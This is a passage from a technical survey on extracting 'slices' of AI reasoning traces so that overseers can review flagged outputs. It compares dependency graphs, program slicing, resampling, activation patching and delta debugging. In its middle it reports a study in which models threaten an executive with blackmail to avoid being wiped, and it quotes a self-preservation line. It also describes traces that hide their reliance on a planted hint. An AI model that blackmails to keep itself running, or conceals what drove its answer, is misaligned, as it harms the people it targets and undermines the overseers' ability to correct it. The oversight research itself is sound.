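Much of the gain came from detecting accumulation errors. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o recognised 13% of these errors with the full context and 45% with premises, while its score on other errors rose only from 48% to 55%. So having a graph to follow may have helped more than having less to read. The method also raised more false alarms. On correct MATH solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy in classifying steps fell from 99% to 92%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 96% to 78%. If human reviewers react the same way to steps shown out of context, they will wrongly reject some good outputs.

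Replacing GPT-4o's own premises with the reference ones made almost no difference on MATH (76.5% against 76.8%). Judging a step seems harder than finding its premises, at least on short solutions.

### Newer extractors

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. More recent tools give newer models much the same task. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 list the premises of each checkable step and explain why each premise was necessary, and Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro to build their graphs. These models have probably improved on the figures above, but measurements of precision and recall on long traces are scarce.

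*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs of long traces pair by pair, using an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the extractor. The same model had 51% precision on MATH when it listed premises step by step. The paper reports 85.3% agreement among judges on 95 links. This gives some confidence in the labels but doesn't measure how many links the extractor missed.

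Re-running the model is not necessarily more accurate than reading the trace. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) looked for premises by substituting terms and observing how GPT-4o responded. On 50 synthetic logic problems, this method reached 79% precision and 82% recall.

### Detours, restarts and repetition

The solutions in Mukherjee and colleagues' test mostly went straight to an answer. Reasoning models also abandon attempts, return to earlier ideas and repeat the same result several times. How someone chooses to represent these steps in a graph of the trace largely determines what the slice will contain.

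Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-Math*, avoid most of the difficulty by graphing only the final solution that the user sees, without the thinking before it. Each node is a conclusion, and each arrow is the inference that justifies it. They call a solution logically closed if every step except the final one supports some later step. Slicing such a solution backward from its answer keeps every step, so it doesn't reduce what an overseer has to check.

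One of their examples asks how many integers k from −300 to 300 give the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k exactly one real solution. The equation implies x = 1 ± √k, and only the plus sign keeps x − 1 positive, so each positive k gives exactly one solution and the answer is 300. In one possible solution, the model first concludes that there are always two solutions, then corrects itself and answers 300. No later step depends on the mistaken conclusion, so a slice would drop it. Final solutions contain relatively few such steps because the model is supposed to leave its dead ends in its thinking, but an overseer reading a long trace has to deal with all of them.

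#### Abandoned attempts

Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, build a graph from the thinking itself. They split it at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and a language model adds each piece in turn, either as a new node or by merging it into an existing one. Their instructions require a new attempt to branch from an earlier result that still stands, never from the attempt just rejected, so an abandoned attempt ends up on a side branch with no path to the answer.

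Under this rule, the approval in the refund trace would not depend on the proposal to offer store credit. Control dependence raised the question of whether an answer depends on the choice to abandon an alternative, and under this rule it doesn't. That suits a reviewer who is checking the refund, but not one who wants to know why the agent rejected store credit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, also draw abandoned attempts as branches, but the language model can choose a new step's parents only from the current main branch and a few endpoints of other branches. This keeps the prompt short, but later steps may be unable to link to a result from the middle of an abandoned attempt. Suppose the agent worked out the $480 total in the middle of a branch about store credit, then used the total again after dropping that idea. The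 approval could not link back to the total, so the slice would omit both the total and the unit price used to calculate it.

They then extract a "dominant path" from the start of the trace to the answer and use it to judge the quality of individual steps. Such a path is shorter than a slice because it can leave out side premises. In the refund trace, the path 4, 5, 9, 10 includes the miscount but leaves out the 30-day rule and the amount.

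#### Repeated steps

Banfi and colleagues label each link with a type. A step can draw an inference from another step, use it as background, comment on it, repeat it, or plan or check the reasoning. They then merge steps that repeat each other, which affected 10.8% of the nodes in their graphs.

Merging can create loops. If step 3 states a result, step 5 uses it, and step 7 derives it again from step 5, then merging steps 3 and 7 produces a node that both depends on step 5 and supports it. The backward walk still stops because it never adds a step twice, but the slice contains the support for both statements of the result, including any later recheck. This makes the slice longer, but finding a minimal set of premises would require choosing between two equally good derivations of the result.

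The link types could be useful for slicing, although Banfi and colleagues didn't design them for that. A reviewer checking an answer could follow only the inference and background links. A reviewer who wants to know why the model changed course could also follow the planning and checking links, which are the closest to control dependence.

The arrows cannot show whether a step is true, so a reviewer still has to read the steps in the slice. Banfi and colleagues trained a neural network on the graphs without the text. It recognised 66.5% of the redundant steps but only 7.9% of the steps that a judge model had labelled as hallucinated.

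#### Pruning

Yuan and colleagues built their graphs to shorten traces for training, and their pruning rule differs from slicing. They label each node as progress or review, where review means checking or restating earlier material. They delete a review node if fewer than two later nodes descend from it, or if it lies in the last tenth of the graph's depth. Pruning cut the average trace from 27.8 to 15.6 nodes and from 6,468 to 4,439 tokens. Almost all the deleted nodes were reviews.

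To test whether the pruning had removed anything important, they gave 1,000 traces to a 7-billion-parameter model and had it write the answers. It was right 98.95% of the time with the full trace, 93.7% with the pruned one, and 73.6% with a trace simply cut to the same length. Pruning did much better than crude cutting, but the five-point drop from the full trace suggests that some of the deleted checks mattered. A late check can expose a mistake, and this rule deletes late checks by design.

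The graphs cost $20 for 3,335 traces. In a manual check of 100 nodes, the labels "progress" and "review" were right about 90% of the time, and 85% of the nodes held a single reasoning step. The check did not cover the links. The graphs would be a problem for reviewers because the instructions forbid separate nodes for routine calculation, and each node holds a summary instead of the original text. The miscounted days in the refund trace would probably be hidden in a node such as "checks the refund deadline".

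### Language models as program slicers

Nobody has an independent record of the true dependencies in prose, so the tests above compare one reader's judgement with another's. Code allows a stricter test because its dependencies follow from the rules of the programming language.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CoRe*, tested ten models on 180 functions of 21 to 100 lines in C/C++, Java and Python. An analysis tool labelled the dependencies, and people then checked them. The questions covered data dependence, control dependence and information flow, which combines the two and so comes closest to what a program slice follows. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall:

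| | Data | Control | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair questions, F1 (%) | 88.5 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| Complete list exactly right (%) | 49.4 | 75.7 | 26.7 |
| Average number of items in the list | 7.7 | 4.0 | 17.0 |

F1 is a single score that combines precision and recall. The first row shows that the model was good at deciding whether one element depends on another. The second row shows how often it could name everything that a given element depends on, with nothing missing or extra, which is what a reviewer needs. Some gap between the rows is expected, because a model that judged each of 17 items correctly 92.5% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right only about 27% of the time.

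Some of the difficulties Xie and colleagues identify would carry over to reasoning traces. Models did worse on longer functions, and better when the prompt left out the irrelevant parts of the file. Requiring them to spell out the chain of dependencies made them more likely to report a dependency, which raised recall and lowered precision. Tools that ask for a reason with every premise may have the same bias. The largest drop, of up to 49.5 points, occurred when a line depended on a later one, as happens in loops. That problem would not arise in traces, where a step can depend only on earlier steps.

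*SLICEMATE* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to produce complete slices. One agent drafts a slice, adding functions and files as it finds calls to them. A second agent checks the draft for irrelevant statements and then for missing ones, and a third makes the repairs. These two repeat their work up to five times. Annotators prepared 2,200 correct slices by hand, 2,000 for programs of about 30 lines and 200 for real projects averaging 2,106 statements.

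| Programs | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Python | 97.5 | 95.2 | 69.3 |
| Short, Java | 94.8 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Large, Python | 93.1 | 68.9 | 2.0 |
| Large, Java | 89.6 | 67.5 | 6.0 |

On large programs, almost everything in SliceMate's slices belonged there, but nearly a third of what should have been included was missing. Such omissions are hard for a reviewer to notice because what remains looks sensible. JavaSlicer, a conventional tool, did worse on the large Java programs, with a recall of 37%, so project size is a problem for other slicers too. Without the checking and repair agents, SliceMate's recall on large programs was only 40% for Python and 48% for Java. A trace slicer could copy this part of the design by giving a model the full trace and the finished slice, then asking which steps the answer depends on are missing from the slice.

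An incomplete slice can still contain the fault. Chang and colleagues sliced from the failing test for known bugs in large projects. The slices averaged 93 lines. They included at least one faulty statement for 91% of the Python bugs and 93% of the Java bugs, and every faulty statement for 71% of the Python bugs and 84% of the Java bugs. Each slice of a large program cost about $0.15. These are good results for debugging, but a reviewer hoping to clear a flagged output might take a slice with a missing step as evidence that nothing is wrong.

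A slice written by a language model can also contain statements that were never in the program. In *SLICEFORMER*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this by restricting what the model can write. They also train the model on data flow. Together these changes raised the rate of exact matches by 6.4% on Java and 21.9% on Python over the best earlier method. For reasoning traces, an easier safeguard is to have the model return only step numbers and use ordinary software to copy those steps from the trace word for word.

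## Dynamic slicing: finding dependencies by changing steps and re-running the model

A dynamic slice of a trace consists of the steps that change the flagged output when the overseer changes them and re-runs the model. Korel and Laski could slice a program dynamically after a single run, but slicing a trace this way requires new runs, usually at least one per step.

Researchers use five kinds of change. The last column shows how much computation it takes to test every sentence in a 144-sentence trace, the average length in the main resampling study.

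| Change | What the overseer compares | Cost for 144 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the step and keep the rest | The answer | 144 short runs |
| Rewrite the step and let the model continue | The answer | 144 runs for each version tried |
| Resample the trace from that step | How often each answer occurs | 14,400 runs, at 100 per sentence |
| Block attention to the step | Predictions for the later words | 144 passes over the existing text |
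| Replace the model's activations at the step | The answer | 288 runs, two per sentence |

The last two need access to the model's internals. The others only need a way to give the model a partial or altered trace and have it continue.

### Deleting and rewriting

Deletion is the cheapest of these tests, because the model writes nothing except its answer. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, score a step by how much the model's loss rises without it. The loss is low when the model gives its original answer a high probability:

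```
necessity(step t) = loss(trace without t) - loss(full trace)
```

This test's weakness is that it leaves the later steps in place. If the overseer deletes the miscount in step 5 of the refund trace, step 9 still contains the claim that the request is in time, and the model can approve the refund from that claim alone. Deletion therefore tends to make the last few steps look more important than the steps they came from.

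Rewriting a step and discarding everything after it avoids this problem. If step 5 now gives 37 days, the model has to write steps 9 and 10 again in light of the new figure. But the overseer has to choose the new wording, and the result can depend on that choice.

### Resampling from a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model choose the replacement. They cut the trace just before a sentence and had the model write the rest 100 times. They compared the answers with those from 100 runs that kept the sentence and continued from there. (Those runs also serve as the comparison for the next sentence, so 100 per sentence are enough.)

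Many of the new runs begin with almost the same sentence as before, which reveals little about whether it matters. The comparison therefore uses only the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning. A separate model scores the similarity of the two sentences, and a score below 0.8, the median, counts as different. The importance of sentence Sᵢ is then the KL divergence between two distributions of answers:

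```
importance(S_i) = KL( answers when a different sentence replaces S_i
                      ‖ answers when S_i stays )
```

They applied this to a small open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on ten competition problems, with one right and one wrong trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. New runs start halfway through the trace on average, so testing every sentence takes about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times the length of the trace, if each run ends up as long as the original. An overseer could use fewer tokens by stopping once the model has settled on its answer, which the study defines as giving the same answer in more than 98% of new runs.

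Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, such as a decision to go back and reconsider, had the highest importance. Recalled facts and calculations scored lower, although they made up more than half of all sentences. A second small model, based on Llama 8B, showed the same pattern.

When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations shifted the answer most. The two findings are compatible, because the model can need a calculation that it would make anyway. Once the refund agent has written that four units cost $120 each, it will almost always write a total of $480. Forcing an answer before the agent writes the total would show that it needs the total, but resampling would show no effect because the agent would compute it again.

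One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes up to four binary digits, so the model at first moves toward answering 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. At sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of ending with the right answer rises sharply. The forced-answer test misses this sentence because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. A static slice might miss it too, since a decision to calculate something isn't a premise for the answer. Resampling detects something close to control dependence in a program, because sentence 13 determines which calculations follow.

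The same runs can also link one sentence to another. The link's strength is the difference in how often the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the earlier one. In one trace, the model counts the digits printed on the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place made the sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely. Some links are negative. Adding up the 4s made the model 22 points less likely to recheck the hundreds place. A static slicer would not include that link, because the check doesn't use the total as a premise. These are total effects, which include any influence through the sentences in between, so an overseer who has measured each sentence's effect on the answer doesn't need to trace links backwards through a graph.

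Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. Traces from these problems probably contain more decisive steps than ordinary traces, in which the model would often reach the same answer even if it took different steps.

### Blocking attention

Attention is the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token contributes to a language model's processing of later ones. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This takes far less compute than resampling because the model only reprocesses the existing text. It is also meant to isolate direct effects by keeping the sentences in between unchanged.

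In the binary-digits trace, this method linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 to the later remark that 19 and 20 disagree, and linked that remark to the resolution of that disagreement. A reviewer could easily follow this chain.

However, the two methods agree only loosely. Their estimates of link strength correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given the noise in resampling and the difference between direct and total effects. An overseer would still get rather different slices from the two methods. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training, so some of the measured change may come from the disruption itself.

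### Replacing activations

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested steps with activation patching, which replaces activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Their tasks are chains of two to six lookups among made-up facts. For each step, they prepared a second prompt in which one altered fact leads to a different result, and saved the model's activations at the tokens where it stated that result. They then re-ran the original prompt, substituting the saved activations at the tokens where the model stated the original result. If the final answer changed to the one that the altered result implies, they counted the step as load-bearing.

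Qwen3-4B's answer changed as predicted 76.9% of the time, compared with 88.2% for text editing. Placing the same activations at a random position changed the answer as predicted only 11.3% of the time. The gap between the original method and text editing was widest on the easiest chains, at 20 points for two lookups, compared with 7 points for six.

Part of this gap is probably because the model can re-read edited text. But when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the altered fact in the prompt itself, which the answer certainly depends on, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. So some of the gap seems to come from patching being an imperfect way to change what the model has read.

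The smaller Qwen3-1.7B passed the test for 68% of steps in chains of two lookups and 30% in chains of six. Text editing gave figures 9 to 19 points higher. A reviewer who relied on edits would see some of the decline but overestimate how much this model uses its longer traces.

Because the experiment uses made-up facts, the model can't know the answer from training, and every change has one predicted result, so a random disturbance seldom counts as a success. Real traces lack both advantages. A flagged refund doesn't come with a second prompt that differs in exactly one fact, and a model asked to research or plan can reach the same conclusion by several routes. The experiment also used only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which left 120 of 250 for the smaller model. Flagged outputs, however, are often wrong. Results from two small models in one family also can't establish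 how today's much larger models behave. Larger models may use their written steps more reliably, as the comparison suggests, or may do short lookups without needing to write them down.

### Content that comes back

Replacing a sentence once doesn't keep its content out of the trace, because the model may write the same thing later. In *Thought Branches* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly. After each run, they find the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is too similar, they resample again from that point. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes before its content stops reappearing. They then measure the sentence's importance using only runs in which its content never reappears.

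They tested this on traces in which a model blackmails someone. The model plays an email assistant and learns from a company's inbox that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. For each of four open reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

When each sentence was replaced only once, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When sentences were replaced until their content stopped reappearing, planning sentences stood out, such as a decision to email Kyle a threat. Sentences about self-preservation mattered very little, though a reviewer could easily take one like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" for the motive. They disappeared after one to four rounds of replacement, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only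 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a shift in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% would give about 0.002.

Macar and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence about self-preservation, not proof, since a motive could affect the model without appearing in the text. An overseer who slices a trace by replacing each sentence once may underrate the plan that led to the blackmail, because the model can write the plan again.

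### Edits the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as doubts or ethical concerns. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in another context. These inserted sentences had little effect on how often the model turned to blackmail or, in a similar scenario, to whistleblowing. Sentences with similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

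Part of the reason is that the model sometimes ignores text that doesn't fit. In the blackmail traces, it ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of its own. The two kinds of insertion led to an immediate change of plan about equally often (65% and 67%), so much of the difference in outcomes presumably arises later, when the model returns to its earlier plan.

Text edits can therefore mislead in both directions, because they seem to overstate dependence in the lookup tasks and understate it here. But the two kinds of edit differ. Altering a looked-up result changes something the next step has to use, whereas the model can answer yes to a remark such as "But wait, is this really the right approach?" and continue. Changing 27 days to 37 in the refund trace is the first kind of edit, so its result should be easier to trust than the result of adding a general warning.

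### Repairing an agent's steps

An agent's steps include actions, and changing an action changes the result that comes back from the outside world. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) takes a failed run and has a language model write up to three corrected versions of each step. For each correction, the system re-runs everything after the changed step. A step counts as responsible for the failure if at least one of its corrections makes the run succeed. A run of n steps needs up to 3(n − 1) re-runs, because the final answer is left out.

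On more than 3,000 tasks, this repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate was highest for grade-school maths (52.4%) and lowest for hard questions that need web searches (21.9%). Local corrections can't help much when the agent never found the information it needed.

These results show that many failures have a local fix, but they are weaker evidence of which step caused the failure. In the refund trace, the agent would correctly refuse if step 5 gave 37 days or if step 9 said the request was late. Since either change alone fixes the outcome, both steps would count as responsible, even though step 9 follows correctly from the earlier miscount.

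The method also needs a criterion for success, which a reviewer of a flagged output often doesn't have. The prompts for corrections included the right answer for reference, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, performance fell by 21 percentage points on the hard web questions and 6 on a set of medical browsing tasks, but barely changed on grade-school maths.

Re-running actions also requires a copy of the environment where actions have no real consequences, since the overseer can't have the agent approve a real refund 100 times. Recorded tool results can partly replace this copy, but there is no recording for an action that the agent didn't take the first time. Bonagiri and colleagues could execute the changed code for programming tasks, but for browsing tasks they used a language model to predict how the altered run would have ended. They checked 30 repairs by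 hand on each of the two browsing benchmarks and confirmed about 91% and 86% of them.

### When either of two steps is enough

Suppose the refund agent finds the 30-day rule twice, once on the shop's policy page (step A) and once in an email from a manager (step B). The runs might come out as follows:

| Steps in the trace | Output |
|---|---|
| A and B | Approve |
| B only | Approve |
| A only | Approve |
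| Neither | Ask for the refund policy |

An overseer who deletes one step at a time sees only the middle two rows, concludes that neither step matters, and removes both. The resulting slice contains the refund approval but no rule that allows it.

Programmers ran into the same problem. In *ORBS*, Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2014) give an example in which one line sets a to 1, the next sets b to 1, and a third divides 5 by a + b. The program prints only whether the quotient is positive, so either of the first two lines can be deleted without changing the output, but deleting both makes the program divide by zero. They tested a technique called critical slicing, which tries deleting each line separately and then removes every line whose deletion made no difference on its own. Only 11 of its 37 slices worked, and the rest failed to compile or gave different values.

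#### Keeping each deletion

Observation-based slicing makes each successful deletion permanent before trying the next. If deleting step B changes the output once step A is gone, B stays. The method goes through the program from the last line to the first and repeats until it can't remove anything else.

It also tries deleting up to three neighbouring lines together, because some lines, such as the start and end of an "if" block, can only be removed together. The detour about store credit in steps 6 to 8 of the refund trace may work the same way. If the overseer deletes only step 8, where the model drops the idea, the model may offer $432 of credit. If the overseer deletes all three steps, the model will probably still approve $480 in cash, so group deletion removes a detour that single deletions could leave in the slice.

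Correct slices require more runs. For a calendar program of 344 lines, critical slicing compiled the program 344 times, while observation-based slicing compiled it between 824 and 855 times, depending on the criterion. On two files of the Unix shell bash, observation-based slicing deleted 9,417 of 10,804 lines, but needed 42,793 compilations and almost six hours on a standard PC.

Chowdhury and Manocha use a similar procedure on traces. In each round they test removing each remaining step, then delete the one whose removal does the least harm, provided the answer stays the same. For a trace of 144 steps this takes at most 10,440 tests, compared with 2¹⁴⁴ for testing every subset. On traces that averaged only about ten steps, the procedure removed 46% of the steps and kept the original answer in 86% of cases. The 86% is puzzling because the procedure is supposed to accept only deletions that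 keep the answer.

#### Delta debugging

Delta debugging starts with large groups. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which uses it to shorten the examples in a prompt, sets out the algorithm. Applied to a trace, it works like this:

1. Split the steps into two groups.
2. If one group alone still produces the output, keep only that group and start again.
3. Otherwise, if the output survives without one of the groups, delete that group and continue with the rest.
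4. If neither works, split the steps into twice as many groups. Stop when single steps have been tried without success.

If a trace has eight steps and its output needs step 3 and either step 5 or step 6, neither half of the trace is enough alone, so the algorithm moves to pairs of steps. It can delete steps 1 and 2, then 7 and 8, then step 4 and finally step 5, which leaves steps 3 and 6. This takes 16 different tests. Deleting one step at a time from the end, and keeping each deletion that preserves the output, leaves steps 3 and 5 after ten tests, including a final check that each is still needed.

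Delta debugging does better than observation-based slicing when the output needs only a few steps out of very many, because a single test can remove a large block. On Binkley and colleagues' programs, it usually did much worse. For a text editor of 1,481 lines, it needed 109,376 compilations, while observation-based slicing needed 7,844. The gap may be smaller for reasoning traces, because text can't fail to compile.

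Both methods guarantee only that no single remaining step can be removed without losing the result. A smaller slice may exist unless the test is monotone, meaning that adding steps never undoes the result. *SkillReducer* (2026) makes this assumption for delta debugging, but traces violate it whenever adding a step such as "Wait, let me recount" would change the output. Both methods also look for a small set of steps that is sufficient, so they keep only one copy of the 30-day rule. If that copy is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, the agent may still approve the refund because of the other copy. To find the second copy, the overseer has to delete the first and search again.

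### Random outputs and thresholds

A program usually gives the same result each time it runs on the same input, so each test has a clear outcome. A model's output is usually partly random, so an agent might approve the refund in 80 of 100 runs with step 5 in place and 65 of 100 without it. Dependence is then a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how large the difference must be to include a step in the slice.

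If the threshold is low, some steps will pass it by chance. With 100 runs for each version of the step and outputs split about evenly, about one comparison in 20 would show a difference of more than 14 percentage points even if the step had no effect. That means about seven sentences in a trace of 144. Reducing this margin to 5 points would take about 770 runs for each version. Bogdan and colleagues face the same problem with their importance scores because they discard runs in which the new sentence resembles the old one. They warn that a score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten runs remain.

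Repeating tests also increases the number of runs that group deletion needs. In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) run each test N times and count the failure as reproduced only if it occurs in more than K of them. They used delta debugging on an Amazon contract-checking system that had reported a mismatch between two account numbers that differed only in their hyphens. In 28 runs, they reduced 21 relevant passages of input to 3, including an instruction that account numbers "should strictly match", which had led the model to treat the two numbers as different. This failure was consistent enough to isolate easily, but one that occurs in only a fifth of runs would need many repeats of each test.

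A high threshold can also cause problems, because it can miss an influence that is spread over the whole trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint from a professor that favoured a wrong answer. They chose traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied increasingly long portions of these traces into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. A slice limited to sentences with large individual effects could therefore be nearly empty, even though the whole trace changed the answer.

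For failures that occur in only some runs, Zhu and colleagues suggest a method that needs much less computation, which compares about ten complete runs without changing them. It scores each passage of input by the share of failing runs that cite it, minus the share of successful runs that do. A passage cited in every failing run and no successful run scores 1. A high score can direct a reviewer to a likely cause, but it may only reflect what the model had already decided. In a study of how a model screens job applications, Macar and colleagues found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no causal effect.

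The same study spread its resampling over 500 traces for each version of an application, resampling each sentence only once and grouping sentences with similar meanings. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified pushed the model strongly toward rejection. An overseer with hundreds of similar flagged outputs could find recurring causes this way, but the results would be too noisy to explain a single output.

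### When the reviewer cannot re-run the model

Sometimes the overseer has the trace but can't re-run the model from a changed step. The developer may have withdrawn the model, or may not let outsiders give it a partial trace to continue. An agent's environment may also have changed, so a search or database query now returns different results.

The overseer can re-run the trace with a different model in place of the original. When Chowdhury and Manocha gave other models the shortened traces, these models reached the original answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% for full traces and 64% for random selections of the same length. The steps that mattered to one model were therefore mostly enough for another. But a substitute model can reach the answer because the remaining steps justify it or state it outright, so its answer can't show whether the original agent would have refused the refund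 after counting 37 days. The overseer mainly learns which steps support the answer, and a static slice can show that with much less computation.

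## Soundness and precision: missed steps and unneeded steps

A slice can miss a step that matters and include one that doesn't, whether the overseer makes it by reading the trace or by re-running the model. The overseer can check an unneeded step in a few seconds, but a missed step can hide the reason an output is wrong.

A slice is sound if it contains everything the slicing criterion depends on. Its precision is the share of its contents that the criterion depends on. It is minimal if no slice for the same criterion is smaller.

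### Why program slicers include too much

Weiser proved that no algorithm can find a minimal slice of every program, using an example much like this one:

```
1  read(x)
2  if x > 0 then
       (a long computation that never uses x)
3      x := 1
   else
4      x := 2
5  write(x)
```

The criterion is the value of x at line 5. If the long computation finishes, the slice needs line 3, because the program sometimes prints 1. If the computation runs forever, the program never reaches line 3, and a minimal slice would leave it out, because a slice only has to match the original on inputs for which the original halts. An algorithm that always found the minimal slice could therefore determine whether any computation halts, which is impossible.

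Practical slicers aim for soundness and accept some extra statements. Masud and Lisper (2020), in *Semantic Correctness of Dependence-Based Slicing for Interprocedural, Possibly Nonterminating Programs*, prove that following data and control dependences gives correct slices even for programs that call procedures or never halt. Hajnal and Forgács (2012), in *Understanding Program Slices*, explain that the extra statements come from what a slicer can't determine from the code. It may follow a path that no input could take. If a statement reads memory through a pointer, the slicer may be unable to determine which value is there, so it keeps every statement that could have set that value. Weiser makes a similar worst-case assumption about code the slicer can't analyze, treating each call to it as if it read and changed every variable within its reach.

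### Shorter slices that give up some safety

The slices that result can be too long to read. Sridharan, Fink and Bodík (2007), in *Thin Slicing*, found that slices of Java programs typically include most of the program. A thin slice keeps only the statements that compute or copy the value of interest. In one of their examples, a program stores first names in a list and prints "Joh" for John Doe because it cuts the name one character short. The ordinary slice contains all the code in the example, including the code that sets up the list, while the thin slice contains only the six statements that trace the name back through the list to the faulty cut.

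The researchers simulated a programmer who starts at the failure and follows the dependences outward. To find the bugs, the simulated programmer inspected 3.3 times as many statements with ordinary slices as with thin ones. Slicing helped with 13 of the 19 bugs. No people took part, and the researchers had already identified the control dependences that mattered, so the simulated programmer never had to look for them.

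A thin slice of the refund program leaves out the date test at line 5. If a programmer had typed 300 days there instead of 30, the thin slice would not contain the fault. In *A Study of Effectiveness of Dynamic Slicing in Locating Real Faults*, Zhang, Gupta and Gupta found that slices that followed only data dependence contained 12 of 19 real faults, and the other seven required full slices.

Sridharan and colleagues address this by letting the programmer expand a thin slice on request, which eventually gives back the ordinary slice. In their tests, the control dependences that mattered were almost always close to a statement in the thin slice, as line 5 is to line 6. A reviewer could expand a slice of a trace in the same way, starting with the seven steps that supply the content of the approval and asking why the agent chose cash to see steps 6 and 8. But a decision in a trace can be a hundred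 sentences away from the calculation it led to, so the reviewer may not realise there is anything to ask about.

Another way to shorten a slice is to rank its contents. Zhang, Gupta and Gupta, in *Pruning Dynamic Slices With Confidence*, start from a run that printed some correct values before it printed a wrong one. If a statement contributed to both, the correct values are evidence that it worked properly. Its confidence is

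```
confidence = 1 - log(Alt) / log(Range)
```

Range is the number of values the statement could have produced, and Alt is the number of those that would have left the correct outputs unchanged. Suppose Range is 16. The confidence is 1 if Alt is 1, meaning that only the actual value gives the correct outputs. It is 0.5 if Alt is 4, and 0 if Alt is 16.

Removing only the statements with a confidence of 1 made slices 1.8 to 191 times shorter on average, depending on the program. This pruning lost the faulty statement in one of 89 runs, where two mistakes had cancelled out and produced a correct value. Removing everything that had contributed to any correct output lost the fault in 12 of the 89. None of the thresholds the researchers tried in between gave a good balance. Reading the remaining statements from the lowest confidence upward usually reached the fault sooner than reading outward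 from the failure.

The same reasoning can shorten a slice of a trace. If the shop's records confirm that the customer paid $480, a mistake in step 1 or 2 is unlikely, because it would probably have changed the total. The reviewer can check the rule and the dates first and leave those two steps for last.

As the late refund showed, a dynamic slice can leave out a test if the code it controls never ran. Zhang, Tallam and colleagues note in *Towards Locating Execution Omission Errors* that failures caused by code not running are hard to locate with dynamic analysis. The pruning study includes such a case in the compression program gzip. One remedy is to add every branch that could have changed the result had it gone the other way, but this produced a slice of 348 different statements. The pruned slice had six statements and missed the fault, but adding one such branch at the slice's starting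 point was enough to reach it. Expanding a short slice can therefore take much less reading than including every such branch from the start.

### Two standards for a trace

A statement in a program names the variables it uses. A language model, by contrast, has all the earlier text in view when it writes a step. Liu and colleagues represent this with a second graph, in which every earlier step has an arrow to every later one. The two graphs give different probabilities for a trace:

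```
full graph:      product over i of  P(step i | problem, all earlier steps)
support graph:   product over i of  P(step i | problem, support of step i)
```

The full graph is the one that matches how the model writes, so the only slice guaranteed to be sound for the model's behaviour is the whole trace up to the flagged output. Weiser makes the same worst-case assumption about code the slicer can't see. For a trace of 156 sentences, this slice saves the overseer no reading. Most of those sentences probably have very little effect on the output, but any shorter slice depends on an estimate of which ones the overseer can ignore.

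Soundness for the written argument is an easier standard to meet. It requires every step that the justification of the output needs, and a careful reader could in principle find them all. A slice can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose an overseer changes single steps of the refund trace, lets the agent continue 100 times from each version, and gets these results:

| Change | Approves $480 in cash |
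|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Step 5 says 37 days | 93 |
| Step 8 says the customer would accept credit | 12 |

The seven-step slice (steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10) is sound for the argument because it contains the amount, the rule, the dates and the miscount. It isn't sound for the behaviour, because it leaves out step 8, which strongly affected what the agent did.

A slice for the behaviour might consist of steps 1, 2, 6, 8 and 10. It explains the amount and the choice of cash, and leaves out the miscount because the agent would almost always have approved the refund anyway. A reviewer who saw only these five steps could not tell that the request was a week late.

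A slice therefore needs a label stating which standard it is meant to meet. Otherwise a reviewer may assume that a slice containing a complete argument is also a complete explanation.

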